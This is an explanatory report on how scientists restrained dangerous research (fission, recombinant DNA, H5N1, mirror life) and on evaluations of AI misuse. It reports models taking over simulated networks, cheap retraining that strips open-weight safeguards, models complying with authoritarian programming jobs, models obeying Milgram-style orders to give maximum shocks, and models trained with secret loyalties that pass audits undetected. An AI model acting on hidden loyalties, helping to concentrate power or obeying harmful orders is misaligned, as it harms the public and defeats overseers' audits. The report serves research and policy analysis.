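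### Why self-censorship worked in 1940

In 1940, American physicists withheld fission research from publication, which they had failed to do in 1939. Szilard held back his paper on reactor design. Columbia's George Pegram asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant graphite could be used to build a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton, who did not realise he had described the easiest route to a bomb, agreed to delay a paper predicting that reactors could make a new element, later named plutonium, that would also undergo fission.

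In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that same route because they hadn't seen its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then wrote to the editors of scientific journals and asked them to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists could publish on the subject, without government involvement.

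France was falling to the German army at the time, so the danger was much easier to see than in 1939. Scientists also gave up less under Breit's plan. He promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. He needed only a few editors to cooperate, and they could stop a paper even if its author had never heard of the plan.

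#### What secrecy did to the German programme

Weart suggests that withholding the carbon measurement might have changed the course of the war. German physicists measured carbon's absorption themselves, got a figure that was too high, and gave up on graphite. They turned to heavy water but never got enough of it. On this account, publishing Fermi's paper would have corrected their mistake.

Later research makes this less likely. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements using modern data. They express absorption in millibarns, where a lower number is better for a reactor:

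| Material | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 |
| Best American graphite, 1942 | 4.1 |
| German graphite | 7.7 |

A German physicist had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. The German graphite contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. By February 1942 the German army knew about the boron, but thought it practically impossible to make purer carbon. The Americans had found exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, and could order the country's largest graphite manufacturer to give them priority. Germany was short of coke even for making steel.

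Fermi's figure might have encouraged the Germans to look for purer graphite sooner, but they would still have had to obtain it. They might also have missed the figure. Ord points out that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements for graphite in a leading American journal in 1940, apparently without anyone in Germany noticing. Withholding Turner's paper seems to have achieved even less against Germany, where physicists had worked out the same route to a bomb by July 1940. It may have mattered more for the Soviet Union, which learned about plutonium from spies in 1943.

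Germany fell behind mostly for other reasons. The historian Walker considers the two countries' programmes comparable until the summer of 1942, when the United States began investing in huge factories and Germany did not. MIRI's *New report*, a summary of Katja Grace's study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference in the end. They were still reasonable, because nobody in 1940 could be sure that Germany would not build the factories.

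#### Who controlled the secret

Secrecy also revealed information. Soviet scientists guessed in 1940 that the United States was working on a bomb because well-known physicists had stopped publishing. In August 1945, three days after bombing Nagasaki, the American government released an official history of the project with the most sensitive details removed. The first edition accidentally included a sentence about a problem with reactors, which the second edition left out. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned from the omission that the problem was important.

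Secrecy's larger effect was to change who made decisions. Wellerstein describes how control of the secret passed from individual scientists to journals, then to civilian officials, and by 1943 to the army. The people who set up each stage expected it to be temporary. Even military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war, but much of it became permanent.

The scientists lost their say in nuclear policy as the army gained control. President Roosevelt gave policy decisions to a small political committee, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush told the physicists not to discuss or suggest policy. In July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first telling it the full terms of surrender and giving it a chance to accept them. The petition never reached Truman. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, responded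 by dismissing many of the signers.

Szilard had started the secrecy to keep a weapon from a dictator, but the secrecy also helped give a few American officials sole control of that weapon. His views also changed. Hargittai recounts in *Leo Szilard* that in 1944 he wanted the world's uranium controlled, by force if necessary, and that after the first Soviet test in 1949 he supported building an American hydrogen bomb.

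### Bohr's open world and the Baruch Plan

Bohr drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, learned about the bomb project, and tried to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to consult the Soviet Union before anyone used the weapon. *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950) includes parts of his wartime memoranda. In July 1944 he warned that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage from the bomb.

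Bohr's proposal went well beyond open publication. Countries would give each other full access to scientific information and also open every major factory and military project to international control. Each could then see that the others weren't secretly preparing for nuclear war. He argued that secrecy makes countries fear the worst about each other, and that this fear drives arms races. He also thought the countries that led in nuclear technology should make the first offer, because they had the most valuable information to share.

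Churchill rejected Bohr's plan. Ord thinks Bohr had convinced Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, say that Roosevelt mainly came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. Ord argues that, in hindsight, the plan seems to have risked little because Soviet spies already had much of the information. But it could succeed only if Stalin opened Soviet factories to foreigners, which he had no intention of doing.

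#### Three plans for international control

In March 1946 a group of consultants including Oppenheimer drew up a detailed American proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They didn't think inspectors alone could stop countries from cheating, so they wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every facility that could be used to make a bomb. Countries could still have power stations, supplied with material that the consultants wrongly believed could be made useless for weapons.

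The authority would spread its plants across several countries. If the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would start with a large advantage. The dispersal was meant to solve the problem of a monopoly by leaving little to gain from a takeover, without relying on the people in charge to be trustworthy.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it in June 1946. He left mining to private companies and insisted on swift punishment for violators. He also wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect themselves. The Soviet Union replied with a plan under which countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain.

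The table compares what each side would have given up, and when.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet uranium and facilities | Destruction of American bombs |
| When the United States disarms | At the end | Within three months |
| Who punishes violators | The United Nations, without a veto | Each country's own courts |
| Risk to the United States | Small, since it could stop partway | Giving up its bombs with little assurance that others would not build any |
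| Risk to the Soviet Union | Revealing its facilities to a country with bombs | Small |

On 31 December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan for international control of atomic energy by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Department of Energy's *International control* says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. The United States and the Soviet Union continued to work on bombs throughout the talks.

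Better diplomacy might have helped a little. Baruch spent a lot of effort on the veto, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider strategically irrelevant because a great power that broke the treaty would face the threat of war whatever the voting rules. He had rewritten the earlier plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for it.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed anyway. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb Soviet facilities. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and wasn't afraid of an arms race. Many American officials wanted to keep their bombs because they expected the US monopoly to last for years. A less ambitious agreement may have been possible. A former adviser to the French delegation wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that a Soviet proposal from 1947 closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, although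 this doesn't show that Stalin would have honoured the proposal.

#### Four years of monopoly

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first one. One American war plan had assumed the monopoly would last until 1956. Groves had compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Bush and his colleague James Conant had been much closer in 1944, when they warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

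Controlling raw materials had not prevented this. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but lower-grade ore was too common for them to control.

The United States did not use its four-year nuclear monopoly to take over the world, which is weak evidence against the view that a monopoly on a powerful technology leads to domination. In 1947 the country had fewer than 20 bombs, and a war would probably have led to a Soviet occupation of Europe. The public was tired of war, and officials who expected a long monopoly saw no need to hurry. Even so, several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union could build a bomb, and so did the philosopher Bertrand Russell, according to someone who heard him speak. A government that was sure of winning quickly and knew its lead was about to end might have attacked.

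### Recombinant DNA: a pause with an end date

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium related to ones that live in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment.

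In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the most useful method for such work and were better placed than almost anyone to do it.

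Biologists seem to have observed the pause almost everywhere, even though many laboratories could have broken it. It was narrow and meant to last only until a conference could discuss the risks. Anyone who went ahead would also have risked losing their colleagues' respect and their funding.

About 140 scientists attended the conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, along with lawyers and journalists. The scientists agreed to replace the pause with graded containment, in which the precautions depend on the estimated danger of an experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American biomedical research, turned this into formal guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. The lowest required little more than good laboratory practice, while the highest required airlocks, sealed cabinets and filtered air.

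The guidelines also required weakened bacteria for riskier experiments. Researchers engineered a strain that needed nutrients it could not get in the human gut, so it would die if someone swallowed it. This precaution didn't depend on researchers always being careful. It didn't exist when Berg wrote his letter, and the delay gave researchers time to develop it.

NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1978 onwards as evidence came in, and within a few years most experiments needed no special precautions. In one test, scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can drop restrictions when a danger turns out to be smaller than they feared, but it is weaker evidence that they could keep restrictions if the danger were real and the work profitable.

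Biologists still disagree about whether the pause was worthwhile. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later regretted it as an overreaction. But the pause did little harm. It lasted about seven months, and in 1978 scientists used the new methods to make human insulin in bacteria. Nobody in 1974 could have known that the experiments were safe without doing some of them.

The people at Asilomar discussed accidents but left out deliberate misuse. Around the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a large secret programme to make biological weapons using genetic engineering. A voluntary agreement among university scientists provided no way to detect or stop it.

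Non-scientists had little say at Asilomar, but some of them objected later. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied the evidence. The panel allowed the work with extra safeguards, a conclusion close to the experts'.

Companies soon gained much of the power over the technology. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in 1974, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that received NIH funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. Berg later argued that scientists should agree on rules while most experts still work for public institutions, because it would be too late once companies dominated the research.

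### Bird flu: a fight over publication

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That year, groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier's group altered H5N1, while Kawaoka's put one of its genes into the 2009 pandemic flu virus.

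The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which mutations health officials should watch for. Critics feared that the virus might escape from a laboratory, or that someone would use the papers to make it. In December 2011 a board advising the American government recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. As in 1940, the plan was to share the full results privately with people who needed them.

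This time it failed. Nobody had a system for deciding who should receive the details, and those who needed them included health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks. Experts convened by the World Health Organization, many of them flu researchers, recommended full publication. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the American board reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared within months.

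The Dutch government had also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal, and he applied for one under protest. A single government could therefore have blocked publication, at least for a while.

Flu researchers had meanwhile voluntarily paused such experiments, at first for 60 days and eventually for about a year. The pause gave governments time to write review procedures, but the researchers who agreed to it still thought the work was valuable, and they resumed it in early 2013.

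The next pause came in October 2014, when the American government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or better able to spread among them. Earlier that year, government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these incidents involved the new flu viruses, but they made an escape seem much more likely.

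The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing proposed experiments one at a time. The reviewers worked largely in private and considered only a handful of projects. In 2018 they allowed work by both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups to continue. The decision became public only when a journalist reported it the next year.

Policy tightened again after the Covid-19 pandemic, amid arguments over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. The government published broader rules in 2024. In May 2025, before those rules could have much effect, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written stricter rules. He also asked for a plan to cover research without federal funding, which the earlier pauses had barely affected.

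After more than a decade, people still disagree about whether the experiments were worth doing. Supporters say the experiments proved that H5N1 could adapt to mammals and helped officials interpret new strains. Opponents reply that officials could have prepared for that possibility anyway, and that a virus in nature may adapt through different mutations. The two sides have no agreed estimate of the benefit or the chance of an escape, so each can describe itself as protecting the public.

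### Mirror life: stopping before anyone can start

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of each. Their proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria, could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

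A mirror bacterium might not starve, even though most food has the wrong handedness for it. Some nutrients, such as glycerol, are the same as their mirror images, and many ordinary bacteria can live on them. A technical report of about 300 pages sets out this and other evidence.

They recommended that nobody try to make mirror bacteria, and that funders not support such work, unless strong evidence emerged that it was safe. Several of them had an interest in the research going ahead. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell herself but gave it up after studying the risks.

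"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take large investments. The warning was unusually early. Szilard had only weeks between the discovery of fission and the French paper, and critics of the bird flu experiments began arguing about publication when the viruses already existed.

The warning about mirror bacteria is easier to criticise because nobody can test one without making it, so the case relies on what scientists know about ordinary bacteria and mirror molecules. Some biologists consider the danger too speculative or too distant to justify restrictions. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image proteins, has objected to rules that might also stop research on mirror molecules. These molecules could be used in long-lasting drugs, because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down.

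The scientists who issued the warning largely agree with him about the drugs. They want work on mirror molecules to continue, since chemists can make many of them without mirror cells. The difficult cases are between mirror molecules and mirror cells. A mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, would make large mirror proteins much easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Scientists disagree about whether to stop before or after building one.

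### When restraint has lasted

Across these cases, restraint lasted longer when few people could do the work, the harm was plain and stopping cost little.

| Case | How many could do it | How plain the harm was | What stopping would cost | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two or three groups | Doubtful to most physicists | Priority, funding and nuclear power | Weeks |
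| Fission, 1940 | A few American laboratories | Plain, with a war on | Little, since credit was only delayed | Until the government took over |
| Recombinant DNA | Many laboratories | Speculative | A large part of biology | About seven months, then looser and looser rules |
| Altered H5N1 | A few specialised laboratories | Severe, but experts disagreed about the odds | Disputed, with little money involved | Months for the papers, about a year for the voluntary pause, three years for the funding pause |
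| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Severe if the warning is right | Small, if work on mirror molecules continues | Since 2024 |

The first case shows that having few researchers in a field isn't enough to keep results secret. Only two groups were measuring the neutrons from fission in early 1939, and one refusal ended the plan for secrecy. The same physicists accepted secrecy a year later, when the danger was clearer and they had less to lose.

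Recombinant DNA fits this pattern less well. Many laboratories could have done the experiments, the danger was uncertain and the potential benefits were huge, yet almost everyone waited because they expected to start again soon. The pattern does fit what happened afterwards, when the restrictions were gradually relaxed as the danger seemed smaller and the work became more valuable.

Bird flu is also a partial exception. Few laboratories could do the work and it wasn't worth much money, but the researchers who could do it were the ones most convinced of its value. Researchers held back longest when somebody else controlled something they needed, which was space in journals in 1940 and government money in 2014. This outside control may matter as much as the other three conditions.

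Mirror life fits all three, but it is a weak test because scientists have given up something they could not yet do. They may stop following the current rules once a mirror cell is a year's work away. Four fields are also too few to establish a general rule, and hindsight makes it easy to judge how obvious a danger was.

#### How far AI resembles these cases

Frontier AI resembles fission in early 1939 more than it resembles mirror life. Only a few companies can train the best models, but each has reason to doubt that its rivals would stop. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Stopping would also mean giving up a great deal of money, useful products and medical research. AI executives would understand Joliot-Curie's worry about losing funding to whoever published first.

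The biologists' pauses depended on public funding bodies, which have much less influence over companies that get their money from investors and customers. Zaidi and Dafoe list the large role of private companies among the main differences between AI and early nuclear technology. They also think that AI's dangers are harder to see and that outsiders would have more trouble checking what a country is developing. A country that can reliably destroy an attacker with nuclear weapons gains little from having more of them, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful to an army.

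AI is also cheaper to develop than the atomic bomb was. Ord puts the cost of the American bomb programme at about $30 billion in 2016 prices, compared with hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading AI model. If AI companies in one country stopped, governments and companies elsewhere could afford to continue.

The small number of firms that make advanced chips may be the closest thing AI has to a journal editor or a funding body. Governments could use them to slow everyone at once, including companies that had not agreed to it. But this control might not last long. The United States and Britain gained only a few years from their 90% share of the best uranium ore, partly because the Soviet Union had such a strong reason to find more.

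Restraint looks more feasible for particular kinds of AI research than for frontier AI as a whole. Few companies would lose much by agreeing not to train a model on detailed methods for making viruses more contagious, and the harm is easy to explain. Such an agreement would be like stopping work on mirror bacteria while continuing to make mirror-image drugs. Restraint would become harder if general-purpose models could work out the same methods without being trained on them, just as German physicists found the route to plutonium without reading Turner's paper.

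## Experiments on misuse and on AI systems asked to help seize power

Keeping dangerous biological methods out of AI training is worthwhile only if a model would otherwise give someone real help. Controlled uplift studies test this by giving AI models to randomly chosen volunteers and checking whether they do better than a group without them at a task an attacker would have to learn.

The measured benefit of an AI model depends on what the comparison group may use. If that group gets nothing, the benefit includes everything people could have learned from a textbook. If it gets an expert tutor, even a very helpful model may look useless. For misuse by amateurs, the sensible comparison is the ordinary internet, because they would have that anyway. In one large trial, 69% of novices with AI models learned to keep human cells growing in the laboratory, but so did 55% of novices with only the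 internet.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial tested the models' abilities rather than the companies' precautions.

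The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The middle three model the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants knew the goal of each task but got no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

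Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This is weak evidence that the models didn't help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made novices anywhere from about a quarter as likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

Hong and colleagues designed their trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The work was much harder than they expected, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need around 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

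The results based on more successes suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI grew cells about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at that task, compared with 63% of those without it. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

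The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. People who get through an early step are more likely to reach the later ones, so these results are weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be.

The models gave good instructions for growing cells, but they often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong when participants needed to join DNA. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

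A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out, including getting the materials and setting up a laboratory. But they might have years instead of eight weeks, or recruit someone with training. The trial therefore can't show how likely a novice with a model would be to make a dangerous virus.

The study also can't show how much models help novices in late 2026. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. Better models might now help much more if wrong DNA sequences held participants back, but they might not if the problem was poor manual skill. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools for biologists make fewer errors with sequences, and warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

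A December 2025 notice from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports a clearer effect. According to the notice, leading models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. It gives no success rates and no comparison group, so it is hard to weigh against the trial. The two findings are compatible if models help much more with some tasks, such as growing cells, than with others. The tests behind the notice covered only models released no later than October 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

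### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, can test hacking more completely than biology because the whole attack happens on computers and researchers can build the target. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to take over without human help. These tests have no comparison group, so they measure what a model can do alone, not how much it would help a human attacker.

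The first range that a model fully took over was The Last Ones, a simulated company network. AISI says the network has about 20 machines and thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how Anthropic's model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the machines, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm.

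A month later, a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Chance could easily explain the difference between three successes and six. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a range that no model had completed before. Rules that require testing only when a company announces a new model could miss improvements like this.

AISI also estimates the length, in human working time, of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete reliably. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that, as of February 2026, this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of 8 months the previous November. Two later models exceeded even the faster trend. At that rate, models would manage tasks about 12 times as long after 17 months, roughly the time since the novice trial began. Nobody has shown that help with biology improves at the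 same rate, but even much slower improvement could make the trial out of date.

The hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. It has separate corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and software that blocks malicious programs. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break it.

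| Results published in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
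| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

*The count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out one run that an unrelated technical fault cut short, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.*

A model that succeeds in 12 of 12 runs could have a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that would be far higher than the rate of a model that failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

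Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists conditions that made the attack easier than a real one:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- Automated protection was running, but no people or AI systems responded to signs of an intrusion.
- One of Windows's security features was off, and the machines lacked recent updates.
- A setup error let the models start closer to the internal systems than AISI intended, though without login details.
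- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services.

The test's most important limitation is that nobody was defending the network. In a 15-hour run, an alert security team would have time to notice the intruder and cut it off, although the test doesn't show how often a team would. Many organisations have no such team. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

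Each run costs $168, so an attacker could afford many failures. If a model could get into only one real network in 100, and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each break-in would cost about $17,000. Criminals already use AI in real attacks, though mostly with weaker models.

Because AISI had switched off the safeguards, its result also indicates what insiders with exclusive access could do. It shows that they now have a useful weapon that ordinary customers don't, though not that they could break into an army's communications, as in some of the coup scenarios.

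### How long safeguards in open-weight models last

Haigh expects open-weight models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027, since AISI finds that open models lag the best closed ones by four to six months. Because users can retrain open-weight models, researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining.

Researchers have made some progress on preventing misuse, but no method works reliably yet. One approach tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that these methods tend to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best ones. Even if a method did remove the knowledge, a user could supply it again in a prompt.

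Some newer models keep their safeguards through thousands of steps of retraining, but that much retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Removing a safeguard costs far less than training a model, so any group able to carry out a serious attack could probably afford the retraining.

A developer can instead test what its model could do in the worst case by retraining it for harm before release. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models and, as Bengio and colleagues report, found that the altered versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. Such a result is more durable than a safeguard because it indicates that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after tampering. It stops being reassuring once open models have that ability, and better retraining methods or outside tools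 could also show that the test was too optimistic. As of August 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight family for which reviewers knew of such a published test.

### Rules against helping people take power

AI companies also write rules for what their models should do when someone wants help gaining power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) cites two of these rules. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, has a rule against helping to concentrate power illegitimately. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has one against eroding civic participation.

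OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. These two conflict when an official asks for help silencing opponents, because following the official's wishes would reduce everyone else's control over their lives. Applying the word "illegitimate" in Anthropic's rule also takes a lot of judgement. A coup is easy to classify, but a law that weakens the courts is harder because it may have the support of a parliamentary majority.

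Few researchers have tested whether models follow such rules. *The Dictatorship Eval* describes what Hall, its author, considers the first systematic test. In March 2026 he gave five leading models 138 scenarios that drew on the methods of past authoritarian governments, such as building a system to identify protest organisers or hiding an AI model's safety problems from inspectors. He presented them at six levels of difficulty, from blunt requests to ordinary-looking programming jobs, and used AI models to judge the answers.

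Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the blunt requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Claude and GPT-5.4 also resisted when Hall spread a request over several messages.

The programming jobs produced almost the opposite result. Hall asked for routine changes to software whose code made its authoritarian purpose obvious, and all five models nearly always complied. Claude, for example, improved the record-keeping in a system that gave worse answers to people the system had identified as critics of a company. In one of the very rare refusals, Claude declined to improve a program for finding and disrupting political dissidents.

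The programming test more closely resembles how a government or company would use AI to gain power. A plotter who employs AI engineers can split a project into hundreds of small jobs, just as users can split up a harmful biology question. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reports that a later version of the test covered 20 models and that Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests. This overall refusal rate is encouraging, but it matters less than whether models still accept the jobs hidden in code.

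Hall doesn't think models should always refuse. The same request to score citizens' engagement with a public service could come from an honest administrator or a repressive one, and a model often can't tell which. If private companies decide what an elected government may ask of its software, they gain a veto over that government. He concludes more narrowly that models should at least be able to recognise what they are helping to build, and that laws and contracts can settle what they do next.

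#### Who gets refused

Martorell and colleagues tested more models on milder requests. In October 2026 they published the answers of 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese, to 576 requests for help with shifting power. Some requests concerned everyday ambitions, and none specified illegal or harmful means. The researchers also included 192 requests that would not shift power but that models often refuse for other reasons.

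| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| No power changes hands | 20.3% |

The last row is a comparison group of unrelated awkward requests, which models refused almost as often. The models that refused most in one category also tended to refuse most in the others. The 23.6% refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of specific caution about people who want power.

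The change in refusals with the number of people affected is better evidence of specific caution. Models refused 13.8% of requests to take power from one person and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. Refusals of unrelated requests showed no such increase. But models were only slightly more likely to refuse users who already held a dominant position, who have the best chance of gaining power that nobody can check.

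Models also refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent, and the odds of refusal roughly doubled for power-shifting requests. This could slow a plot run largely by AI agents, unless the agents claim to be human.

Martorell and colleagues tested only the first answer a user receives, and they turned off the models' ability to reason before answering. Turning reasoning on lowered refusal rates in a preliminary check of eight models. A higher refusal rate is also not always better, because many of the requests were for help with legitimate goals, such as winning a promotion.

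Two related experiments suggest that models can give way to people in authority. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models on material from real campaigns by authoritarian states to influence opinion abroad. Most helped at least some of the time. Some made the original claims worse by inventing details, while others softened them.

The second experiment copied Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an authority figure told volunteers to give a stranger what they thought were increasingly severe electric shocks. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) put 11 open models under similar pressure in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*. Most of the models reached or came close to the highest shock before they refused. A model may treat such a scene as fiction or recognise Milgram's experiment, so this is only weak evidence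 about how an armed robot would respond to an unlawful order.

### Looking for secret loyalties

A model that refuses to help most people seize power could still be secretly loyal to someone, because developers can train hidden dispositions into it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built small models with a secret loyalty to a particular politician and tested how well auditors could find it. The models behaved normally in most conversations but acted on the loyalty about 70% of the time in the circumstances meant to trigger it.

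The auditors could only exchange text with the models, like outside customers. When they didn't know whom a model served, five standard techniques failed in all 1,800 attempts. Telling them which circumstances triggered the loyalty didn't help. Once they knew the politician's name, the techniques succeeded between 0% and 17% of the time, depending on the technique and the model.

Auditors who had full information faced a different problem, which was false positives. An automated auditor got the smallest altered model to behave loyally in 40% of conversations, but it got similar behaviour from the unaltered version in 70%, so an investigator relying on that test would have identified the wrong model as altered.

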